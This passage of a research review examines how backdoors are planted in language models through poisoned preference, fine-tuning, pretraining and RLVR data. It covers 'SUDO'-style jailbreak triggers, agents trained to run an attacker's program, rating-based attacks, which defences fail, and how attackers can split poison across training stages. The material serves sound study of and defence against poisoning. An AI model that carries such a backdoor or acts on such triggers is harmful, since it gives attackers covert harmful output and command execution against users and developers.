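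Suppressing the same features can also repair the reward model's scores. When the model scored answers, the researchers suppressed the features that the trigger activated most strongly. They compared this with a learned correction based on all the features, and with suppressing a direction in the raw activity. They tested only on pairs that the reward model ranked correctly without the trigger and wrongly with it.

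| Repair | Harmlessness: triggered pairs corrected | Harmlessness: normal pairs still correct | TruthfulQA: triggered pairs corrected | TruthfulQA: normal pairs still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing selected features | 95.1% | 95.6% | 95.5% | 94.0% |
| Learned correction from all features | 21.3% | 97.7% | 91.5% | 99.5% |
| Suppressing raw activity | 0.8% | 98.1% | 2.0% | 90.0% |

Suppressing a few features almost removed the effect of "SUDO", but made the reward model misrank about one more normal pair in 20. The researchers could also trace the suspicious features back to individual words, which in their examples pointed to the trigger. But, again, finding those features required examples with "SUDO". The repair applies only to the reward model, so it would have to come before PPO and would not change a chat model that had already learned the backdoor.

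### Retraining on a known trigger

Once a developer knows the trigger, the obvious remedy is to add it to clean prompts, keep the correct labels, and train the model again.

With DPO, these corrections have a strong effect at first because the backdoored model misranks the answers in each triggered pair, and DPO gives misranked pairs the most weight.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested this on models with 5% of their data poisoned. For the static trigger, the defender needs to know only one sentence, "Now answer the question." AdvBDGen's triggers differ from prompt to prompt, so they assumed the defender had found up to 1,000 of them. They attached each one to its own prompt and to similar prompts, which should help the defender. They also made AdvBDGen put its triggers at the front of the prompt, where the static trigger was.

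Retraining did not eliminate the static backdoor, but weakened it much more than AdvBDGen's. AdvBDGen's backdoor persisted even when the defender had found 1,000 triggers and, in a separate test, when the defender retrained on 80% of the clean data. Using more clean data brought no consistent improvement.

Pathmanathan and colleagues say they used 1,000 triggers to poison the model. But 5% of their dataset is about 3,750 pairs, so the defender may have known only about a quarter of the triggers. That would make the comparison less even than it looks, since the defender knew the entire static trigger.

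The proposed explanation, that static triggers tolerate small changes, would account for variants of the trigger surviving, but not for the exact sentence still working after the model has trained on it with correct labels. The retraining may have been too short or too gentle. Some of the remaining success may also be an artefact of the measure. Even an unpoisoned model would probably score about 16%, so a drop to that level would mean the backdoor was gone.

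These experiments don't settle whether a model trained to ignore one trigger also ignores near misses like those from the contest. A model that has learned to ignore "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" might still respond to the version without the exclamation mark. A cautious developer would retrain on several variants and test on others.

### Safety training without the trigger

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested whether more safety training would remove a trigger that the developer doesn't know. They trained their poisoned models for three further epochs on Anthropic's harmlessness data, which contained neither kind of trigger.

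| Poisoning rate | Static trigger, before | Static trigger, after | AdvBDGen, before | AdvBDGen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 26% | 29% | 22% |
| 3% | 58% | 37% | 46% | 35% |
| 4% | 61% | 43% | 49% | 35% |
| 5% | 64% | 44% | 57% | 47% |

They conclude that the two kinds of trigger were equally resilient. Success rates after safety training were similar, but the static trigger started higher and lost more at every poisoning rate. At 1% poisoning, it fell from 50% to 26%, not far above the 16% that an unpoisoned model would probably score. At 5%, it still worked on a large share of prompts.

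Safety training can easily leave a backdoor in place because a backdoored model already refuses most harmful requests when the trigger is absent. Training examples without the trigger therefore leave little to correct, and none of them contradicts what the model learned about the trigger.

Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried planting a second, benign backdoor with a secret trigger meant to switch on safe behaviour, but it did not protect the model against AdvBDGen's triggers. They suggest that a safety trigger is hard to learn because most of the training data already rewards safe answers, so the trigger changes little.

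### Training against disturbances inside the model

Latent adversarial training does much better without knowing the trigger. In ordinary adversarial training, a developer looks for inputs that make the model misbehave and trains on them. The latent version disturbs the model's internal activity directly. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

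where $y$ is the desired answer, $h_\theta$ is the part of the network before the disturbance, $g_\theta$ is the part after it, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. The inner step looks for the most damaging disturbance $\delta$ no larger than $\epsilon$, and the outer step trains the model to answer well despite it. A trigger also changes the internal activity. If the change it causes resembles one of these disturbances, the model learns to resist the trigger without anyone having found the string.

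In the published version of *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan and colleagues tested a method of this kind by Stephen Casper and colleagues. The method greatly reduced the success rates of both the static trigger and AdvBDGen's, though they show this only in a bar chart. AdvBDGen's advantage over static triggers therefore disappears against this defence. They warn that adversarial training often reduces a model's general ability, so the developer must choose $\epsilon$ carefully.

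In BEEAR, which Yi Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, an inner step searches for a change to the model's internal representation that produces harmful answers, and an outer step trains the model to stay safe under that change. The defender needs a set of harmful requests but does not need to know the trigger.

Dutta and colleagues tried BEEAR on a model poisoned with GREAT's angry sentences, using 400 harmful requests for both steps. The attack success rate fell only from 79.5% to 74.9%. Latent adversarial training worked much better in *AdvBDGen*, but the two experiments differ in model, attack and settings. BEEAR looks for one change that works across many prompts. A single fixed trigger may resemble such a change more closely than 2,000 different sentences do, so GREAT may be an unusually hard test for BEEAR.

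### Six defences against GREAT

That experiment tested six defences, including BEEAR, on Llama-3.2-1B with 10% of its data poisoned. Three of the defences filter the training data, and the other three work on the trained model or its output.

| Defence | What it does | Trained triggers | Unseen angry sentences | Unintended harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.5% | 75.8% | 20.7% |
| ONION | Removes training examples with odd words | 69.7% | 70.5% | 21.0% |
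| Spectral signatures | Removes outliers along the main direction of variation | 74.1% | 72.5% | 22.7% |
| Activation clustering | Splits examples into two groups and removes the smaller | 76.4% | 75.2% | 26.3% |
| BEEAR | Trains against internal disturbances | 74.9% | 72.7% | 24.6% |
| WAG | Averages the model's weights with a clean model's | 53.7% | 53.2% | 18.2% |
| CleanGen | Checks each answer against a clean model as it is written | 73.3% | 72.3% | 21.7% |

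Without a matching test on "SUDO", the table can't show that a static trigger would fail where GREAT survives.

Averaging the weights (WAG) removed about two thirds of GREAT's effect on unseen sentences, again using the "SUDO" model's 41.5% on angry prompts as a rough baseline. The effect fell from about 34 points without a defence to about 12 points with WAG. Dutta and colleagues understate this reduction when they call even WAG only marginally effective.

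WAG requires a clean model, which limits its practical use. Dutta and colleagues made theirs by training the same base model on clean Anthropic data, but a developer who can do that could simply deploy the clean model. Averaging is useful only if the suspect model has some other skill worth keeping, and in that case the developer would want to give the suspect model more weight. The attack success rate on trained triggers was 67.2% with 70% of the weight on the poisoned model, and 72.8% with 80%. CleanGen also needs a clean model for comparison, and it lowered the success rate on trained triggers by only 6 percentage points.

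## Evidence on real training pipelines and later training stages

The experiments with "SUDO" follow a data collection process that Anthropic published in 2022. Newer pipelines can differ in who supplies the preference labels, how much data they use, and what training follows. In at least one newer pipeline, a dishonest annotator would have almost nothing to corrupt. But users, data suppliers and people who publish text online may also be able to plant a backdoor.

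### What the experiments assume

Rando and Tramèr's attack on PPO needs an annotator who writes prompts and ranks answers, a developer who doesn't check the labels, a PPO stage that reuses the annotators' prompts, and one party who controls about 5% of the data. Rando and Tramèr say that controlling that much data might be impractical.

Wang and colleagues object that annotators can usually only rank answers. This may be true at many companies, but not for Anthropic's dataset, where the same annotator wrote the prompts and ranked the answers. Rando and Tramèr point out that Anthropic didn't try separating the two jobs because it was getting good results without doing so.

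Anthropic also did little to check labels. Its 2022 paper, quoted in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), says the company "did not filter workers based on agreement" and banned only a few people whose work was very poor. OpenAI did filter its InstructGPT labelers by agreement.

Such a check would make the attack harder, because the attacker would have to label many more pairs. Suppose honest annotators agree with a clean reward model on 75% of pairs. An attacker who flips every label would agree on only 25% and be easy to spot. Flipping only a tenth of the labels would raise agreement to 70%, which could pass for carelessness, but the attacker would then have to label ten pairs for each poisoned one. Poisoning 212 pairs would mean labelling about 2,100, and poisoning 5% of Anthropic's data would mean labelling half of it.

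A more recent pipeline barely involves annotators at this stage. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes DPO data in which other models supply the preferences. In one group of pairs, a 32-billion-parameter model writes the chosen answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model writes the rejected one. In another, a GPT model judges the answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 125,000 pairs in each group and another 10,000 for longer conversations.

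| Assumption | Anthropic's 2022 data | Olmo 3's DPO data |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker writes prompts and ranks answers | One annotator did both | A fixed rule or a GPT model picks the better answer |
| Nobody checks the labels | Anthropic banned a few people but didn't filter by agreement | Models supply the labels |
| PPO reuses the annotators' prompts | Anthropic suggested doing so | DPO takes the place of the reward model and PPO |
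| One party controls 5% of the data | About 2,100 pairs | About 13,000 pairs |

Someone who supplied prompts for Olmo 3 could add a trigger to them, but the rule would still mark the larger model's answer as chosen. To flip the labels, an attacker would have to corrupt one of the models, mislead the judge, or alter the finished dataset. Most of the backdoor experiments simulate an altered dataset, so their results apply to an attacker with that access. Olmo 3 is only one project, and other developers may still rely on human rankings.

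Model-generated preferences can also be flawed without an attacker. In the study of sycophantic agreement, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model showed this behaviour more than twice as often after DPO, and the behaviour persisted through later reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* also reports that both methods of making preference pairs tend to favour longer answers, a bias that the developers tried to control. Wang and colleagues' attacker had to flip labels to produce the same bias.

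### Ratings from users

Users write their own prompts, so the objection that annotators can't write prompts doesn't apply to them. If a developer trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a user can put a trigger in a prompt and then rate the answer. Rando and Tramèr mention that feedback from millions of untrusted users could make preference data even harder to check.

A user can't dictate the chatbot's answers, though, so an attacker has nothing harmful to reward if the chatbot refuses. Real logs do contain harmful answers that an attacker could reward. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) shows a conversation in which a user responded positively after the model gave jailbroken answers.

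*LLM Hypnosis* is the most direct test of this kind of attack. The attacker only writes prompts and rates answers. They ask the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvote the false one when it appears. The researchers mixed these ratings with ordinary feedback and trained Zephyr-7B with KTO, which learns from ratings of single answers.

When 200 of 2,000 examples were poisoned, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal 65% of the time in multiple-choice tests, up from 5%. A similar attack made the model write code with a chosen security flaw in 60% of open-ended tasks. False facts were much harder to plant in open-ended answers. They appeared in 16% of answers when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, and using fewer poisoned examples had almost no effect.

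The researchers call the results for DPO comparable to those for KTO. That fits the open-ended answers, where poisoning had little effect with either method, but in multiple-choice tests the figure was 11% for DPO and 65% for KTO. DPO therefore seems considerably harder to poison in this way.

This attack uses no static trigger, so it is closer to planting false information in a model than to installing a behaviour that a secret string activates. It shows that someone with no special access can change a model by rating its outputs, at least if the developer trains on those ratings without filtering them. The attack has not been tested with a static trigger such as "SUDO", or against whatever safeguards commercial providers apply.

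### Percentages and counts

Most of the backdoor studies report the amount of poison as a percentage. If an attack's success depends on that percentage, a larger dataset protects the developer because the attacker has to poison more pairs. If it depends on the number of poisoned pairs, a larger dataset gives little protection and makes the poison harder to find.

In pretraining, a backdoor's success seems to depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The poisoned documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 documents were enough to implant this backdoor and 100 were not, although the largest models read over 20 times as much clean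 text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The researchers found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning with a backdoor much like "SUDO". They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service gave similar results.

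These models also rarely responded to strings that resembled the trigger. In the SaTML contest, by contrast, the teams found similar strings that worked very well on heavily poisoned models. Whether strings similar to a static trigger also activate the backdoor evidently depends on how the attacker plants it.

Souly and colleagues did not test preference data, and there is reason to doubt that their result carries over to it. Their fine-tuning data always contained as many refusals as poisoned examples, and the clean data they added consisted of harmless instructions, which have little to do with whether the model should refuse. Anthropic's harmlessness data consists largely of attempts to provoke harmful answers, so adding more of it would add thousands of examples that favour refusing. Those examples might counteract the backdoor in a way that harmless instructions don't.

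This could matter most under PPO, where extra honest prompts may teach the chat model to refuse consistently before it has learned the backdoor.

There is little direct evidence on whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters more in PPO. Rando and Tramèr base their view that the share matters more on their two-epoch run at 3%. But that run also had fewer different poisoned conversations than the run at 5%, so either the share or the number could explain the result. Fu and colleagues related a trigger's effect to the poisoning rate, but they too varied the rate within a dataset of fixed size, so the number of poisoned pairs rose with the rate.

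*LLM Hypnosis* did vary the two separately, though with KTO and false financial news. The model chose the false headline 34% of the time before the attack and 73% of the time after training on 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones. The researchers suggest that the poisoned examples all push in one direction, while ordinary feedback is mostly unrelated and can't cancel them. Again, honest safety labels may be more closely related to a jailbreak backdoor.

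Whether a DPO attack depends on the number of poisoned pairs or their share of the data makes a large difference for a dataset the size of Olmo 3's. The best-known attack used 212 selected pairs, or 0.5% of Anthropic's data. If the number matters, 212 pairs would still be enough among 260,000, a rate of 0.08%. If the rate matters, the attacker would need 1,300. For an attack that poisons random pairs at a 5% rate, the corresponding figures are 2,100 and 13,000. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) poisoned about 5% of Olmo 3's DPO data, which took 13,680 pairs. Testing which one matters would require keeping the number of poisoned pairs constant while adding honest pairs about harmful requests.

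### Poison in one stage and clean data in the next

A backdoor planted early also has to survive the training that follows. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The trigger was the fixed natural phrase "I need an honest answer, no games."

The backdoor was first planted through SFT on 4,500 examples of refusals and 20,000 ordinary instructions. Poisoning 2% of the refusals (90 examples) made the trigger work on more than 90% of harmful requests. Further training on unpoisoned harmlessness data from Anthropic, using either DPO or PPO, reduced the trigger's success rate to nearly zero in every model.

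Poisoning both stages gave a very different result. The table shows success rates after DPO for the smallest Qwen3 model. The counts assume that the researchers used all 42,537 of Anthropic's pairs.

| Poisoned refusals in SFT | Poisoned pairs in DPO | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% (180) | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% (638) | 92.8% |
| None | 2% (851) | 100% |
| 0.5% (23) | 1% (425) | 100% |
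| 2% (90) | 0.5% (213) | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that an attacker with a fixed budget of 1.5% does better by splitting it between the two stages. But adding the two percentages makes little sense, because 1% of the refusals is 45 examples and 1% of the preference data is 425 pairs. The split attack used 448 examples and the attack on DPO alone used 638, so splitting looks even more efficient than they suggest. They also describe the attack in the last row as having a larger total budget, but it used only 303 examples.

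In the rows with poison only in DPO, 1.5% chosen at random was enough for a strong backdoor, whereas Llama 2 had needed 4% to 5%. The models, triggers and measures differ, but newer models can't be assumed safe below the older threshold.

Sanderson and colleagues found that under PPO, poisoning only the reward model had almost no effect, even at 5%. When they also poisoned 2% of the refusals in SFT, the trigger worked on the larger models but not on the smallest. This casts some doubt on the 5% threshold from the "SUDO" experiments, because the SFT data there also contained poison, which may have helped a good deal.

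Sanderson and colleagues believe that clean preference training only deactivates the SFT backdoor, because poisoning the later stage raises the attack success rate again. Their main experiments don't quite show this. The later poison was present from the start of DPO or reward model training, so it may have preserved the backdoor rather than revived it. A run on Llama tests the claim better. They planted the backdoor in SFT, applied clean DPO, and then used PPO with a poisoned reward model. The trigger did not start working again, so clean DPO seems to have removed most of the backdoor in that case. However, a backdoor planted during DPO did persist into PPO when the reward model was also poisoned.

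To benefit from both stages, an attack also needs to use the same trigger in each. When two attackers used different triggers, the DPO trigger made Llama's answers much more harmful, lowering the average clean reward score from 1.14 to −5.23, while the SFT trigger lowered it only to 0.44. An attacker therefore needs access to both datasets or an accomplice who knows the phrase.

Clean preference training does not always work this well. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisoned the worked reasoning used to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, then applied DPO with 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions. The attack's success rate fell but stayed above 50%, and the model became worse at its ordinary tasks. The mathematical solutions may not have contradicted the planted behaviour directly enough, whereas Anthropic's data trains a model to refuse the requests that Sanderson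 and colleagues' backdoor was meant to unlock.

Relevance can't be the only factor, because further training on the same Anthropic data left much of the static backdoor in *AdvBDGen* intact. Pathmanathan and colleagues planted that backdoor with hundreds or thousands of preference pairs, while Sanderson and colleagues used at most 180 SFT examples. The amount of poisoned data and the training stage where it enters probably both matter.

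### A trigger from pretraining

The longest training pipeline that a trigger has survived runs from pretraining to a finished agent. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing computer commands, using three further training stages on clean data: SFT, DPO on Anthropic's safety preferences, and GRPO, a newer reinforcement learning method that here used automatic checks to score the agent's attempts.

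The planted behaviour was to download and run an attacker's program. One trigger was a rare string of unusual punctuation marks, and the other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". The researchers let the agent try each test prompt 32 times and counted a success if it ran the attacker's command at least once. These results are for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters.

| Trigger | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
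|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Ordinary file path | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |

Neither backdoor weakened much after SFT. But the rare string was never very effective, and allowing 32 attempts makes it look more effective than it was. If every attempt on every prompt had the same chance of success, a score of 10.5% would mean a success rate of about 0.35% per attempt. Without the trigger, the agent ran the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

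Hu and colleagues conclude that ordinary strings are the more dangerous triggers. Their comparison somewhat disadvantages the rare string, because they placed it in a block of text attached to an unrelated task, while the file path was part of the user's own request. The file path was also less of a static trigger, because the poisoned documents contained many different paths. After SFT, the attack worked about as well with paths absent from those documents (92.0%) as with paths that appeared in them (92.2%).

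How the documents presented the rule mattered at least as much as the trigger. When they stated it in ordinary prose, the rare string scored 10.5%, as shown in the table. When they showed example conversations instead, the rare string scored 0.0% and the file path only 3.2%. The rare string's score with prose documents also rose with model size, from 2.1% on the smallest model after GRPO to 4.0% on the middle one and 10.5% on the largest.

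Hu and colleagues also tested the rare string with fewer poisoned documents. With 2,500 of them, or 0.0005% of the data, the finished agent still ran the command on 1.4% of prompts. This result comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as many poisoned documents produced a rate of only 0.8%, so the exact rates are unreliable.

DPO didn't remove these backdoors, although it had eliminated Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor. The most likely reason is that safety conversations contain almost nothing about file paths or computer commands. A developer can't assume that clean preference training will remove a backdoor unless the preferences cover the planted behaviour. The experiment doesn't show how GRPO would affect a trigger planted through preference data, since all the poison was in the pretraining data.

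### Rewards that a program checks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct. Developers often combine it with GRPO, which has the model write several answers to the same prompt. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, GRPO gives it the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

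where the mean and standard deviation are taken over all the answers to that prompt. If one answer in eight passes the check, it gets a weight of about 2.6 and the others get −0.4. Training makes the successful answer more likely and the rest less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the prompt.

Sanderson and colleagues consider GRPO essentially robust to poisoned preference data because it has no preference labels to flip. An attacker may still be able to poison the prompts. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a jailbreak backdoor with 200 poisoned prompts, about 2% of the training set on average, without changing the checking program. With the trigger, five models gave harmful output in 60% to 76% of tests, compared with 11% to 26% after clean training. Performance on mathematics, science and programming barely changed.

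Two hundred poisoned prompts worked about equally well in training sets of different sizes, which is further evidence for measuring poisoning by the number of examples instead of the percentage. When Guo and colleagues compared training methods using between 50 and 200 poisoned examples, SFT was the easiest to backdoor and RLHF was the hardest. Others also had difficulty getting a backdoor through PPO.

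Their trigger is a long set of instructions, unlike "SUDO", and they admit it is easier to detect than a short trigger. It also has some effect as an ordinary jailbreak. On one benchmark, adding it to harmful requests raised the success rate on an unpoisoned Qwen2.5-7B from 2% to 18%, while the backdoored version reached 59%. The study shows that the risk of poisoning remains without human labels, but it doesn't show that a rare word can be planted as a trigger through RLVR.

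Preference data is still used alongside these methods. Olmo 3 goes through DPO before RLVR, so a backdoor could still enter during DPO. How well it would survive RLVR is an open question, though the sycophancy that Olmo 3 picked up during DPO did survive.

### Deployed models

None of these studies reports a backdoor that an attacker planted in a deployed model through preference data. The researchers poisoned their own test models. A harmless accident at OpenAI gives some idea of how a corrupted reward can affect a real product.

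Starting with GPT-5.1, ChatGPT mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward signal had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

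The "Nerdy" personality setting worked a little like a trigger, but the habit of mentioning goblins spread to other modes. The habit was also hard to remove. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company retired the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had the "Nerdy" personality.

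OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins in GPT-5.5 as soon as they tested it, because the problem was visible to anyone. A backdoor with a secret trigger would be harder to notice, since the model would behave normally for everyone except the attacker, who has good reason to keep quiet. If a harmful conversation did come to light, investigators might well mistake it for an ordinary jailbreak. A company that found a backdoor might also prefer not to announce it.

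The lack of reported cases should therefore change our estimate of the risk very little. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that some deployed model has such a backdoor, and a 10% chance that the public would have heard about it by now if one did. Hearing nothing then lowers our estimate only to about 18%. These numbers are invented, and there are reasons to start below 20%. For example, jailbreaks already give attackers much of what a "SUDO" trigger would, without months of work inside a company's data pipeline.
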